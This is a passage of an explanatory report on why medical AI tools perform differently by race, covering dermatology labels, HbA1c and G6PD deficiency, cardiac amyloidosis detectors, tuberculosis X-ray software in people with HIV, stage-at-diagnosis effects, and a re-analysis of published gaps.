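If the experts who label training images overlook redness on dark skin, a model can learn to overlook it too. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs labelled with visible signs such as redness and scaling. Among images of the same disease, the odds of a redness label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If experts marked redness in 60% of the light-skinned images of a disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skinned ones. Labels for small bumps and scaling, which do not depend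 on colour, showed no clear difference.

A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, even though it wasn't given the patients' skin types. This shows that the model learned the labelling pattern, but not that it lost accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the dark-skinned patients really had redness. Li and colleagues tried to check the labels against captions reviewed by other dermatologists, but those dermatologists had seen only the same photographs, and the result was inconclusive.

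Automatically checking labels for errors could make the problem worse. One common method flags labels that differ from a trained model's predictions. It flagged "redness present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Images of dark skin already had few redness labels, and a developer who deleted the flagged ones would remove many of them.

### Melanoma on palms, soles and nails

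Acral melanoma grows on the palms or soles or under the nails. *A Narrative Review of the Evolution of Diagnostic Techniques and Treatment Strategies* reports an American registry rate of about 2 cases per million people a year from 2006 to 2015, with no significant difference between racial groups. But acral melanoma made up 33.6% of melanomas in Black people, 23.1% in Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 1% in non-Hispanic White people. As with receptor-negative breast cancer in Ghana, the share is higher in the first two groups because other types of the cancer are rarer.

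The exact share of melanomas in Black patients that are acral is uncertain. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* (Culp and Lunsford, 2019) reports that 16.7% of melanomas in Black Americans were recorded as acral, but 63.8% had no recorded subtype. Among those with a recorded subtype, the acral share was therefore about 46%. In a South African study of patients from 1972 to 1985, the share was 54% in Black patients, according to *Acral lentiginous melanoma*.

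A model trained mostly on White patients' melanomas will have had very few examples from palms and soles. If it detects 90% of other melanomas but only 60% of acral ones, and acral melanomas make up 33.6% of cases in Black patients and 1% in White patients, its overall sensitivity would be 79.9% in Black patients and 89.7% in White patients. That gap of nearly 10 points is larger than the 1.7 points in the earlier breast cancer example, mainly because the shares differ by 33 points instead of 10. The gap is hypothetical because the skin-tone tests described below do not report sensitivity for acral melanoma separately.

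### How dermatology models perform on dark skin

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined published tests of models that classify skin lesions. The average AUC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, but only six of the 18 studies reported results by skin tone. The gap between settings was about as large, with an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone images. If more of the dark-skinned patients' images came from phones, part of the apparent skin-tone gap would be due to image quality.

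The mix of diseases may matter even more than skin tone. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (*Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, 2026) tested a network trained on images of skin cancers and similar growths. It recognised an average of 62% of the images in each category of familiar conditions. On a collection consisting mostly of rashes, infections and other non-cancerous conditions, the average was 21%, even after the researchers trained a new final layer on examples of them. Random guessing would score about 14%.

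By comparison, four models had gaps of 10 to 18 points between the skin tones they classified best and worst. The cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin. The two effects are hard to compare exactly, because the skin-tone gap comes from a different task, telling malignant from benign lesions. Each skin-tone group also had only 55 to 77 test images, so a gap of several points would be likely even if a model worked equally well on all of them.

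A Google model tested on 2,500 cases from Californian clinics gave a similar result. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found that the model's errors were associated with certain types of skin condition but not with demographic factors. But only 63 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI. An accuracy estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

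General-purpose chatbots can also interpret photographs, and results for them conflict. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Diverse Dermatology Images, a Stanford collection of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and similar numbers of images of light, medium and dark skin. Gemini diagnosed cancers less accurately on dark skin than on light or medium skin, though the dark-skin group had only 48 cancers. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not improve their diagnoses.

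Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no systematic decline in performance on darker skin. They gave GPT-5.2 images of 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and asked whether each lesion was malignant. Using magnified images alone, the model identified 81% of malignant lesions in the two darkest groups combined and 42% in the other three. It correctly classified 50% of benign lesions in the two darkest groups and 59% in the rest. The model therefore called lesions malignant more often on darker skin. Its overall accuracy was only 56%, little better than guessing, which left little room for a drop on darker skin.

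The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that an older model, ChatGPT-4o, was less accurate for melanoma on skin types III to VI. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two specialist medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on type VI skin, scoring 28% and 10%. By contrast, *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy across all six types for its own model. Some models have therefore been less accurate on dark skin in tests, but not all have, and few studies separate the effect of skin tone from that of the mix of diseases.

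### A diabetes test that reads too low

Doctors usually diagnose type 2 diabetes with a blood test for glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c). Glucose sticks to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, and builds up over each cell's life. The percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached therefore reflects average blood glucose over the previous few months. A result of 6.5% or more usually counts as diabetes.

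The test reads too low if red blood cells die early, because glucose has had less time to build up. This happens in people with too little of the enzyme G6PD. Variants that cause the deficiency protect against severe malaria and are most common in people with ancestry from Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men, who have only one copy, are affected more often than women.

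Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, studied two British collections of genetic and health data. About one in seven Black men and one in 63 Asian men carried a G6PD deficiency variant, but fewer than one in 50 carriers had a recorded diagnosis. Carriers' HbA1c was on average 0.9 percentage points lower than non-carriers', although their glucose levels were almost the same. Among people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes since 2011, when HbA1c became the routine diagnostic test, carriers were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than non-carriers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7).

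The effect can make the test useless. In *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, a study of African immigrants in the United States, the highest HbA1c reading among people with G6PD deficiency was 5.6%. The threshold for further investigation was 5.7%, so the test missed everyone in this group who had abnormal glucose levels.

Sickle cell trait (carrying one copy of the sickle haemoglobin variant) can also make HbA1c read low. Martin and colleagues did not measure its effect and recommend further research, partly because the trait and G6PD deficiency often occur together.

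Researchers have measured the resulting errors in QDiabetes, a British calculator that estimates the risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. One version uses only clinical information such as weight, smoking and family history, and another adds HbA1c. Martin and colleagues compared two hypothetical 40-year-old Black men who both had a 48.6% risk under the first version. When HbA1c was added, the estimate rose to 71% for the man given the average value of non-carriers who later developed diabetes (6.2%), and fell to 30% for the man given the average value of carriers who later developed it (5.6%).

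The same problem appeared in real patients. Among Black men who later developed diabetes, adding HbA1c to the calculator reduced the share classed as high-risk by 75 percentage points in carriers and 28 points in non-carriers. An overall measure of classification still improved in both groups because adding HbA1c also removed many false alarms. A developer who looked only at that measure would not notice how many future cases the calculator missed.

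### What happens when HbA1c is the training label?

QDiabetes uses HbA1c as an input. A different problem arises when developers use it as the label a model learns to predict. For example, suppose they train a model to recognise diabetes from retinal photographs, and label everyone with an HbA1c of 6.5% or more as diabetic. A man whose glucose level would normally produce a reading of 7.2% would have a reading of about 6.3% if he carried a G6PD variant. The developers would therefore label him healthy.

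Suppose the data include 1,000 Black men with diabetes, 150 of whom are carriers, and 100 of those carriers have readings below 6.5%. Suppose also that diabetes is always visible in the photographs. The effect of the wrong labels depends on whether the model can identify carriers:

- If it can't, it learns that 900 of every 1,000 men with these signs have diabetes. It gives all of them a probability of 90% and correctly flags every one.
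- If it can, for example because developers also give it genetic data, it learns that only 50 of 150 carriers with these signs have diabetes. It gives carriers a probability of 33%. At a threshold of 50% it misses all 150, including the 50 whom the blood test had correctly identified.

More detailed patient data could therefore make this model worse, which fits the earlier mislabelling experiments. The example is hypothetical. None of the studies described here trained a model this way, so the loss from using HbA1c as a label is inferred, while the loss from using it as an input has been measured.

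Adjusting HbA1c by race would not solve the problem. *Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c* reports that average HbA1c is higher in African Americans than in Americans of European ancestry. Martin and colleagues note that the test can overestimate glucose in non-White people without G6PD deficiency. A model that learned to discount high readings in Black patients could be more accurate for most of them but miss even more diabetes in carriers. The variants also occur in other populations, including Sardinians, 11% of whom have the deficiency. *Quantifying the effect of glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on glycated hemoglobin values* found that the deficiency lowered HbA1c by 1.3 points in Sardinian children with type 1 diabetes.

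### A heart disease mistaken for ordinary thickening

In transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a blood protein called transthyretin misfolds and builds up in the heart, making the walls thick and stiff. The disease can develop with age, but inherited variants also cause it. One of them, V142I (formerly V122I), is most common in people of West African ancestry. Kaniper, Lynch and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Cardiac Amyloidosis Findings Are Not Increased in African American Carriers* that an estimated 2–3% of African Americans carry it, and they suggest that many patients with the inherited disease have never been tested.

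High blood pressure also thickens the heart, so doctors can easily mistake one condition for the other. A history of high blood pressure does little to distinguish them. In a study at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, 82% of patients with the disease had such a history, compared with 80% of those with other forms of heart failure.

That study, *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025), tested several detectors on 176 patients with the disease and 3,192 heart failure patients not diagnosed with it. EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo Amyloidosis are neural networks that analyse ultrasound videos of the heart. The Mayo score adds up points for age, sex, blood pressure history and ultrasound measurements.

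| Detector | Sensitivity, Black patients | Sensitivity, White patients | Specificity, Black patients | Specificity, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 88% | 83% | 82% | 92% |
| EchoNet-LVH | 54% | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| Mayo score | 68% | 64% | 86% | 86% |

Hourmozdi and colleagues conclude that the risk of harm from racial bias is low, because none of the detectors missed a clearly larger share of cases in Black patients. Focusing on missed cases is reasonable for a disease that doctors often miss in Black patients. But the study included only 59 Black patients with the disease, so it could not rule out a difference in sensitivity of about 10 percentage points. Some of the study's authors work for Ultromics, which makes EchoGo.

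EchoGo's false positive rate was more than twice as high in Black patients (18%) as in White patients (8%). With 243 Black patients in the comparison group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. EchoGo's positive results were still correct more often in Black patients (54%) than in White patients (29%), because the disease was about five times as common among the Black patients in the study. If the disease had affected 4% of both groups, only 17% of positive results would have been correct in Black patients, compared with 30% in White patients.

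Some of these false alarms may have been real cases. The researchers did not require a negative test for comparison patients with no record of amyloidosis. Missed cases would explain the whole difference if about 25 of the 243 Black patients had undiagnosed amyloidosis. That rate is high but possible, since the study cites evidence that cardiac amyloidosis may account for up to 17% of one common type of heart failure. Genetic tests or heart scans of the patients EchoGo flagged would show how many had the disease.

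Other models use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Amyloid deposits can weaken the electrical signal even as the heart's walls thicken, but this low voltage appears in only 20–74% of cases, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Enhance the Diagnosis of Cardiac Amyloidosis*.

*Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* tested one such model on 440 patients with cardiac amyloidosis and 6,600 others. The AUC was 0.84 overall and above 0.81 for both Black and White patients, but only 0.66 for Hispanic patients. Because 91% of the patients were White, the results for other groups are probably based on few cases. The AUC was also lower (0.75) when the ECG showed signs of a thickened heart, which is when doctors most need help identifying the cause.

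The clearest measured loss of performance among Black patients is EchoGo's lower specificity. The tests found no clear loss of sensitivity, but they were too small to rule one out. They also include no separate results for V142I carriers, so they do not show whether the detectors recognise this inherited form as well as other forms of the disease.

### Harmless variants reported as causes of heart disease

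In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the heart muscle thickens for reasons other than conditions such as high blood pressure. An inherited genetic variant is often the cause. To decide whether a patient's variant is responsible, laboratories check how common it is in other people. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease.

This check fails if the comparison group lacks people of the patient's ancestry. Suppose 3% of people with African ancestry carry a harmless variant that is almost absent in Europeans. In a comparison group of White people, the variant would look extremely rare, and a laboratory might wrongly blame it for a Black patient's hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. That disease affects roughly one person in 500, so a variant carried by 3% of a population could not cause it in most carriers. Including even 100 Black people in the comparison group would probably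 have let the laboratory notice the problem, because there is a 95% chance that at least one of them would carry the variant (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). With only ten, the chance would be 26%.

*Genetic testing including targeted gene panel in a diverse clinical population* describes research by Manrai and colleagues on such errors. Laboratories had reported variants in some African Americans as causes of the disease, but later reclassified them as benign because they were common among African Americans and not associated with the disease. Before then, the false reports had led doctors to screen patients' relatives and advise carriers to limit physical activity. Doctors also overestimated the danger to some mildly affected patients and considered implanting defibrillators.

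People, not AI models, made these classification mistakes. But a model that predicts whether a variant is harmful could repeat them if its developers trained it on the old reports, or if it used a variant's frequency in mostly European data as evidence. Testing it on other variants from the same reports would not reveal the problem. The loss of model performance is only inferred, because none of the evidence here measures it.

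Laboratories now also face the opposite problem of being unable to identify a cause. *Ethnicity, consanguinity, and genetic architecture of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* compared 514 Egyptian patients with 684 patients of mostly European ancestry. It could classify 40.8% of the Egyptians' rare variants as definitely or probably disease-causing, compared with 61.6% of the other group's. *Genomics of pediatric cardiomyopathy* likewise reports that, among children with heart muscle disease, those of African ancestry have fewer known harmful variants.

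Part of this difference may be biological. For example, 2.1% of the Egyptian patients had two faulty copies of the TRIM63 gene, about five times the share in the European group. But researchers have studied the disease far less outside Europe and North America, so they have had less chance to identify harmful variants common elsewhere. A model trained only on known harmful variants might therefore miss more genetic causes in African and Egyptian patients, even if it no longer mistook common African variants for harmful ones.

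## How do co-existing conditions and stage at diagnosis change a model's results?

A second illness can hide a disease, imitate it or distort a test result. For example, chest X-ray software for tuberculosis is less accurate in people who have HIV or who have had tuberculosis before. Advanced disease, by contrast, is usually easier to detect, so a model can show higher sensitivity in a group whose cancers doctors find late, even if it is worse at finding that group's early cancers.

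### How HIV and old scars change a tuberculosis X-ray

Much of the lung damage in tuberculosis comes from the immune system's attack on the bacteria, which can leave cavities, hollow spaces that show up clearly on an X-ray. HIV kills the immune cells that direct this attack. According to the review *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, people with advanced HIV have fewer cavities and more swollen lymph nodes, and the changes in their lungs can be faint or spread out. Some have a normal X-ray. HIV therefore causes a presentation shift, which correcting for prevalence cannot fix.

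Past tuberculosis causes the opposite problem, because healed lungs often keep scars that look like active disease. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, a Kenyan study, found that software had lower specificity in people with a history of tuberculosis, and suggested scarring as the reason.

Some of these false alarms may be useful warnings. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* compared X-ray software with PET–CT, a more detailed scan that also shows how active the tissue is. The software gave higher scores to people whose PET–CT scans suggested inactive tuberculosis than to people with normal lungs or other abnormalities. But over the next five years, doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 18 people without symptoms, and 14 of them had started with scans that suggested active or inactive tuberculosis.

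### How accurate is the software in these patients?

Two large field studies measured both effects. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, combined five South African screening projects. They tested a Dutch program, CAD4TB, on 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without it. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, tested a Google model on 1,827 adults at three Zambian clinics, 192 of whom had tuberculosis. Both teams used laboratory tests of sputum (coughed-up mucus) to decide who had the disease. The AUCs were:

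| Study | With HIV | Without HIV | Earlier tuberculosis | No earlier tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kazemzadeh and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The Zambian results suggest that better training data would not remove the whole gap. At the threshold meant to catch most cases, the Google model's sensitivity was 82% in people with HIV and 90% in people without it. Ten radiologists who read the same X-rays averaged 66% and 83%. Their accuracy does not depend on the model's training data, so their larger drop suggests that the X-rays of people with HIV contain fewer signs of the disease.

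*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 programs on X-rays from 774 South Africans. The programs generally had lower AUCs in people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This does not contradict the other two studies, because only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV, and the researchers used a strict significance test to account for comparing so many programs. A difference had to be more than 10 points to pass that test. Because all the programs analysed the same X-rays, their agreement is also weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be.

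Most people in the survey that supplied these X-rays were Black South Africans, so the effects of earlier tuberculosis and age appeared among people largely of one race. The software would probably do worse on this population than on a mostly White European one, even if ancestry had no effect on the X-rays.

Earlier tuberculosis had a much clearer effect than HIV on qXR, an Indian program. At a threshold of 0.5, its specificity was 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in those who had. Its sensitivity was higher in people with earlier tuberculosis (87% versus 77%), which would fit with scars raising scores whether or not someone currently has the disease.

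Separate thresholds would not solve this problem. Qin and colleagues found that qXR reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.14 in people without earlier tuberculosis and 0.34 in people with it. At those thresholds, its specificity was 66% and 33%, respectively. For every 1,000 people without active disease in each group, the program would send about 340 of those without earlier tuberculosis and 670 of those with it for unnecessary sputum tests.

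### Advanced HIV in Maputo

The lowest sensitivity, 50%, comes from a clinic for advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reports on 238 patients whose X-rays qXR had analysed. Doctors diagnosed 116 of them with tuberculosis, and qXR had flagged 58 of those 116. Its specificity was 92%.

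Doctors made most of these diagnoses without laboratory confirmation, so some may have been wrong. Others may have been tuberculosis outside the lungs, which a chest X-ray can miss. But the program flagged only 13 of the 24 laboratory-confirmed cases (54%), so doubtful diagnoses are probably not the main reason for the low sensitivity, though 24 cases is a small number.

Ruano Camps and colleagues suggest testing a lower threshold. In their data, this would help only a little, because the program classed the X-rays of 43 of the 58 missed patients as normal, typically with scores below 0.1. It classed the other 15 patients' X-rays as abnormal but not suggestive of tuberculosis. Flagging everyone in that category would raise sensitivity from 50% to 63% and lower specificity from 92% to 82%.

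HIV may affect some programs more than others. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches* describes a meta-analysis by Tavaziva and colleagues of 3,727 people. After adjustment, HIV lowered the sensitivity of CAD4TB and qXR by about 13 percentage points, but had no significant effect on a third program, Lunit.

### The World Health Organization's advice

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that countries may use such software instead of human readers when screening people aged 15 or over. The recommendation is conditional because the certainty of the evidence is low. WHO calls it "essential" to set the threshold separately for each program, setting and population.

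In an earlier evaluation that Qin and colleagues cite, CAD4TB reached a sensitivity of 90% at a threshold score of 50 out of 100. At the same threshold, the same version of the program had a sensitivity of only 64% in their own South African sample, and Scott and colleagues measured 62%. To reach about 90%, the threshold had to drop to 3 in one study and 5 in the other.

Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that WHO wants screening programmes to run a short local study on ordinary patients first. This would reveal a badly chosen threshold. But a single local threshold is still a compromise between patients with and without HIV, so a clinic could detect 90% of cases overall and still miss far more than 10% of cases in people with HIV.

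### Kidney disease and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Co-existing conditions can also distort blood tests, including the test for p-tau217, a form of the brain protein tau. Blood levels of p-tau217 rise as amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the brain. Doctors use the test to help decide whether Alzheimer's is causing a patient's memory problems.

Blood levels of phosphorylated tau also rise in chronic kidney disease, probably because damaged kidneys clear the protein more slowly. *Performance of plasma phosphorylated tau 181 and 217 in the community* (Mielke et al., 2022) reports higher levels in people with kidney disease in a general population sample from Minnesota. A patient with kidney disease can therefore test positive without having Alzheimer's disease. This is the reverse of the HbA1c problem, where an enzyme deficiency makes a diabetes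 test read too low.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2023 that kidney disease affected about 20% of Black adults and 12% of White adults. Suppose the p-tau217 test gives a false positive in 10% of people with healthy kidneys and 30% of people with kidney disease. The false positive rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% in Black adults and 0.88 × 10% + 0.12 × 30% = 12.4% in White adults.

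In this example, kidney disease triples a person's risk of a false positive but creates a gap of only 1.6 percentage points between the racial groups. As with tumour subtypes, a comparison by race alone could easily miss the problem. Raising the threshold for all Black patients would be a poor remedy because it would miss more cases of Alzheimer's disease in the 80% without kidney disease.

Taking kidney function into account directly makes more sense, since doctors can estimate it with a routine blood test. Laboratories could also measure the ratio of p-tau217 to other tau in the blood. Janelidze and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Associations of Kidney Dysfunction With Blood Biomarkers of Alzheimer Disease*, found that kidney function had less effect on this ratio than on p-tau217 alone. Poor kidney function seems to raise both amounts, so much of the effect cancels out.

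### The spectrum effect

A model's sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is in the patients used to test it, which researchers call the spectrum effect. The mix of stages affects results in the same way as the mix of subtypes in the earlier breast cancer example. If more of the cases are advanced, overall sensitivity rises even though the model has not changed. The AUC usually rises too, because advanced cases tend to have higher scores. A difference in stage is therefore harder to deal with than a pure difference in prevalence, which does not affect sensitivity or AUC.

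In the South African tuberculosis data, CAD4TB at a threshold of 17 flagged 80% of all people with tuberculosis, but 41 of the 44 (93%) who were probably infectious, most of whom would have had more advanced disease. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since Scott and colleagues counted a patient as probably infectious if an expert saw a cavity on the X-ray. The AUC was also higher in people with symptoms (0.85) than in those without (0.79).

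The same version of CAD4TB did better still among patients who had gone to a clinic because of their symptoms. In *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, a study of 1,392 such patients in Lesotho and South Africa, its specificity was 68% at a sensitivity of 90%, compared with 45% in the community screening that Scott and colleagues studied. HIV cannot explain the difference, because it was more common among the clinic patients (48%) than among the people in the community study (25%). More advanced disease among the clinic patients is a likely reason, though the patients without tuberculosis also differed between the two studies.

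Specificity similarly depends on which people without the disease are tested. In the survey that Qin and colleagues used, only about 26% of the people screened had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, and only they gave sputum samples. Suppose a program gives a negative result to 70% of the people without tuberculosis in that group and 97% of everyone else. Its specificity would be 70% in a study limited to the first group, but about 90% in the whole population.

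### Stage at diagnosis in Black and White women

In breast cancer, stage at diagnosis differs by race. Wilkinson and colleagues found that in Canada, 49.9% of White women's cancers were diagnosed at stage I, compared with 38.4% of Black women's. Age explains only part of this difference, since among patients under 50, 73.8% of Black women were still diagnosed at stage II or later, compared with 63.7% of White women.

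Triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) is probably not the main reason for the Canadian gap either. Women of Southern or East African origin had the lowest share of stage I cancers of any group (30.1%) but the highest share of hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancers among Black women. Central and West African women, who had the most TNBC, had a slightly higher stage I share (35.5%). Both figures come from fewer than 100 cancers, so it is uncertain which of the two groups has the lower stage I share.

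American studies found similar differences. In the largest comparison of stage I shares in the review by Osei-Twum and colleagues, 37.0% of Black women's cancers and 50.8% of White women's were stage I. Several smaller studies found no significant difference, including two of women with low incomes. Those two results would fit an explanation based on access to care, but one of the two studies had only 60 Black and White patients.

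Breast cancer is diagnosed at a much later stage in sub-Saharan Africa than in the United States. *Stage at diagnosis of breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa* (Jedy-Agba and colleagues, 2016) combined 83 studies, in which the median share of patients at stage III or IV was about 75%. In one large American study in Osei-Twum and colleagues' review, the share was 19% for Black women and 12% for White women. The African share ranged from 30% to 100% across studies, so no single stage mix represents the region.

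### How late diagnosis can hide poor early detection

Galleri, an American blood test that looks for many types of cancer at once, detects late-stage cancers far more often than early-stage ones. The test looks for chemical marks on DNA fragments that tumours release into the blood. *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (Klein et al., 2021) reported a sensitivity of 16.8% at stage I, 40.4% at stage II, 77.0% at stage III and 90.1% at stage IV.

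The table applies these sensitivities to two hypothetical groups with 1,000 cancers each. Doctors diagnose half of the first group's cancers at stage I, while the second group's cancers are spread evenly over the four stages.

| Stage | Sensitivity | Earlier diagnosis: cancers | Detected | Later diagnosis: cancers | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16.8% | 500 | 84 | 250 | 42 |
| II | 40.4% | 250 | 101 | 250 | 101 |
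| III | 77.0% | 150 | 116 | 250 | 193 |
| IV | 90.1% | 100 | 90 | 250 | 225 |
| All | | 1,000 | 391 (39%) | 1,000 | 561 (56%) |

The test has the same sensitivity at each stage in both groups, but its overall sensitivity is 17 percentage points higher in the group diagnosed later. That group does not benefit more, because the test detects only 143 of its cancers at stages I and II, when treatment works best, compared with 185 in the other group.

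Now suppose the test's sensitivity at stages I and II is a quarter lower in the second group. Overall sensitivity in that group falls to 52.5%, still far above the first group's 39%. Even if the test missed every stage I and stage II cancer in the second group, its overall sensitivity there would be 41.8%. Reporting only overall sensitivity would therefore make the test appear to work better in the second group, even though it detects a smaller share of early cancers there.

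Comparing the groups stage by stage would reveal the problem, as would applying both groups' sensitivities to the same stage mix. With the first group's stage mix, the second group's lower early-stage sensitivities would give it an overall sensitivity of 34.4%, nearly 5 points below the first group's.

This comparison requires accurate staging. If one group has fewer scans to look for distant spread, some of its stage IV cancers will be recorded as stage II or III. Stage IV cancers are easier to detect, so the test would look better at those earlier stages in that group. Missing records can also distort the comparison. Wilkinson and colleagues could not determine the prognostic stage, which takes tumour biology into account, for 12.9% of White women's cancers and 17.4% of Caribbean women's.

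Stage can also offset the effect of subtype. In an earlier example, doubling the share of TNBC from 10% to 20% lowered a breast imaging model's overall sensitivity by 1.7 points. Suppose another model detects 70% of stage I cancers and 95% of later ones. With the Canadian stage mixes, its overall sensitivity would be 82.5% in White women and 85.4% in Black women, which is 2.9 points higher. A model that is weaker on TNBC could therefore have about the same overall sensitivity in both groups, because later diagnosis raises its sensitivity in Black women. This is less likely in studies that count only cancers found at screening, where the difference in stage may be smaller.

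### What does a model learn when one group is scanned later?

Late diagnosis affects the training data as well as the test results. Suppose developers train a model on scans from two groups, each with 1,000 people and 100 cancers. In this example, a small shadow on a scan can be an early cancer or something harmless, while a large mass is always cancer.

| Finding | Group scanned early | Group scanned late |
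|---|---|---|
| Small shadow, cancer | 60 | 20 |
| Small shadow, no cancer | 90 | 90 |
| Large mass, cancer | 40 | 80 |
| Share of small shadows that are cancer | 40% | 18% |

If the model's inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, for example through the type of scanner, it learns to give a small shadow a 40% probability of cancer in the first group and 18% in the second. Both are correct for these data. At a threshold of 25%, the model would flag small shadows only in the first group. It would detect all the cancers in that group and 80% of those in the second group, which was scanned late. If the inputs don't reveal the group, the model learns to give every small shadow a probability of 31%, because 80 of the 260 are cancer, and flags them in both groups.

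If a new clinic let the second group have scans as early as the first, that group's cancers would appear as 60 small shadows and 40 large masses. The model would still give the small shadows a probability of 18%, so its sensitivity in that group would fall from 80% to 40%, even though earlier scans would make it possible to find more cancers early. Testing the model on old records would not reveal this drop, because those records also come from patients scanned late.

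Removing information about the patient's group would help here, because the model would then flag small shadows in both groups. Jones and colleagues' proof that this cannot improve accuracy does not apply, because the new patients no longer resemble the training patients. If access to scans stayed the same, the proof would apply, and 18% would remain the correct probability.

Late scanning also leaves fewer early cancers for the model to learn from. In this example, the second group supplies only 20 and the first supplies 60. If early cancers look the same in both groups, the model can learn from all 80, but if they look different, the first group's cases are less useful for learning to detect early cancers in the second.

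## How much of a measured gap comes from biology rather than care, equipment or sampling?

No known study has divided a model's racial performance gap into shares for biology, care, equipment and chance. Biology clearly causes one measured failure, in which the diabetes calculator misses cases in men with G6PD deficiency. In chest X-ray models, a good part of the racial gap seems to come from differences between hospitals, and most of the gap shows up in error rates when the same threshold is used for every group. Other gaps, including a striking one in CT scans, were measured in so few patients that chance could explain them.

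### What would support each explanation?

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is no larger than random differences between groups of that size, or it reverses in new data |
| Shared threshold | The groups have equal AUCs, and the group with fewer false positives also has more missed cases |
| Scanners or staining | The gap shrinks among patients from the same hospital and machine |
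| Labelling | The gap changes when experts label the images again without knowing the patients' race |
| Access to care | The gap shrinks among patients at the same stage of disease |
| Ancestry-linked biology | Within one racial group, errors rise with a measured variant or with ancestry proportion, at the same hospital and stage |

Several explanations can be true of the same gap, because a threshold problem is a form the gap takes, while most of the other explanations are causes. For example, dense breasts can raise the scores of women both with and without cancer. False positives may then rise while the AUC stays the same, so a biological difference looks like a threshold problem. Conversely, a poor scanner can lower the AUC without any biological difference.

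The gap that remains after adjusting for everything on record may not all be biological. Suppose an 8-point gap in sensitivity falls to 5 points when we compare patients from the same hospitals, and to 3 points when they are also at the same stage of disease. The last 3 points could come from ancestry, an unrecorded illness, worse labels or chance. If patients at one hospital tend to arrive at a later stage, the shares attributed to hospital and stage also depend on which we adjust for first.

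### Nine published studies, tested again

In a paper first released in August 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues re-tested performance gaps from earlier studies. They examined 22 studies but could use only nine, because the others lacked suitable statistics, numerical results or group sizes. Four of the nine covered chest X-rays (lead authors Seyyed-Kalantari, Glocker, Lotter and Zong). The other five covered mammograms (Yala), abdominal CT (Tayebi Arasteh), tissue slides (Vaidya), skin photographs (Daneshjou) and retinal photographs (Burlina).

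For each comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated how large a gap would arise by chance between groups of the same sizes if the model worked equally well for all of them. They then checked whether the published gap was significantly larger.

| Lead author | Groups compared | Significant AUC gaps | Significant gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari | Race and sex combined | – | 1 of 1 |
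| Glocker | Race | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Lotter | Race | – | 12 of 12 |
| Zong | Race, sex | 1 of 4 | – |
| Yala | Race | – | 1 of 4 |
| Tayebi Arasteh | Age, sex | 0 of 20 | – |
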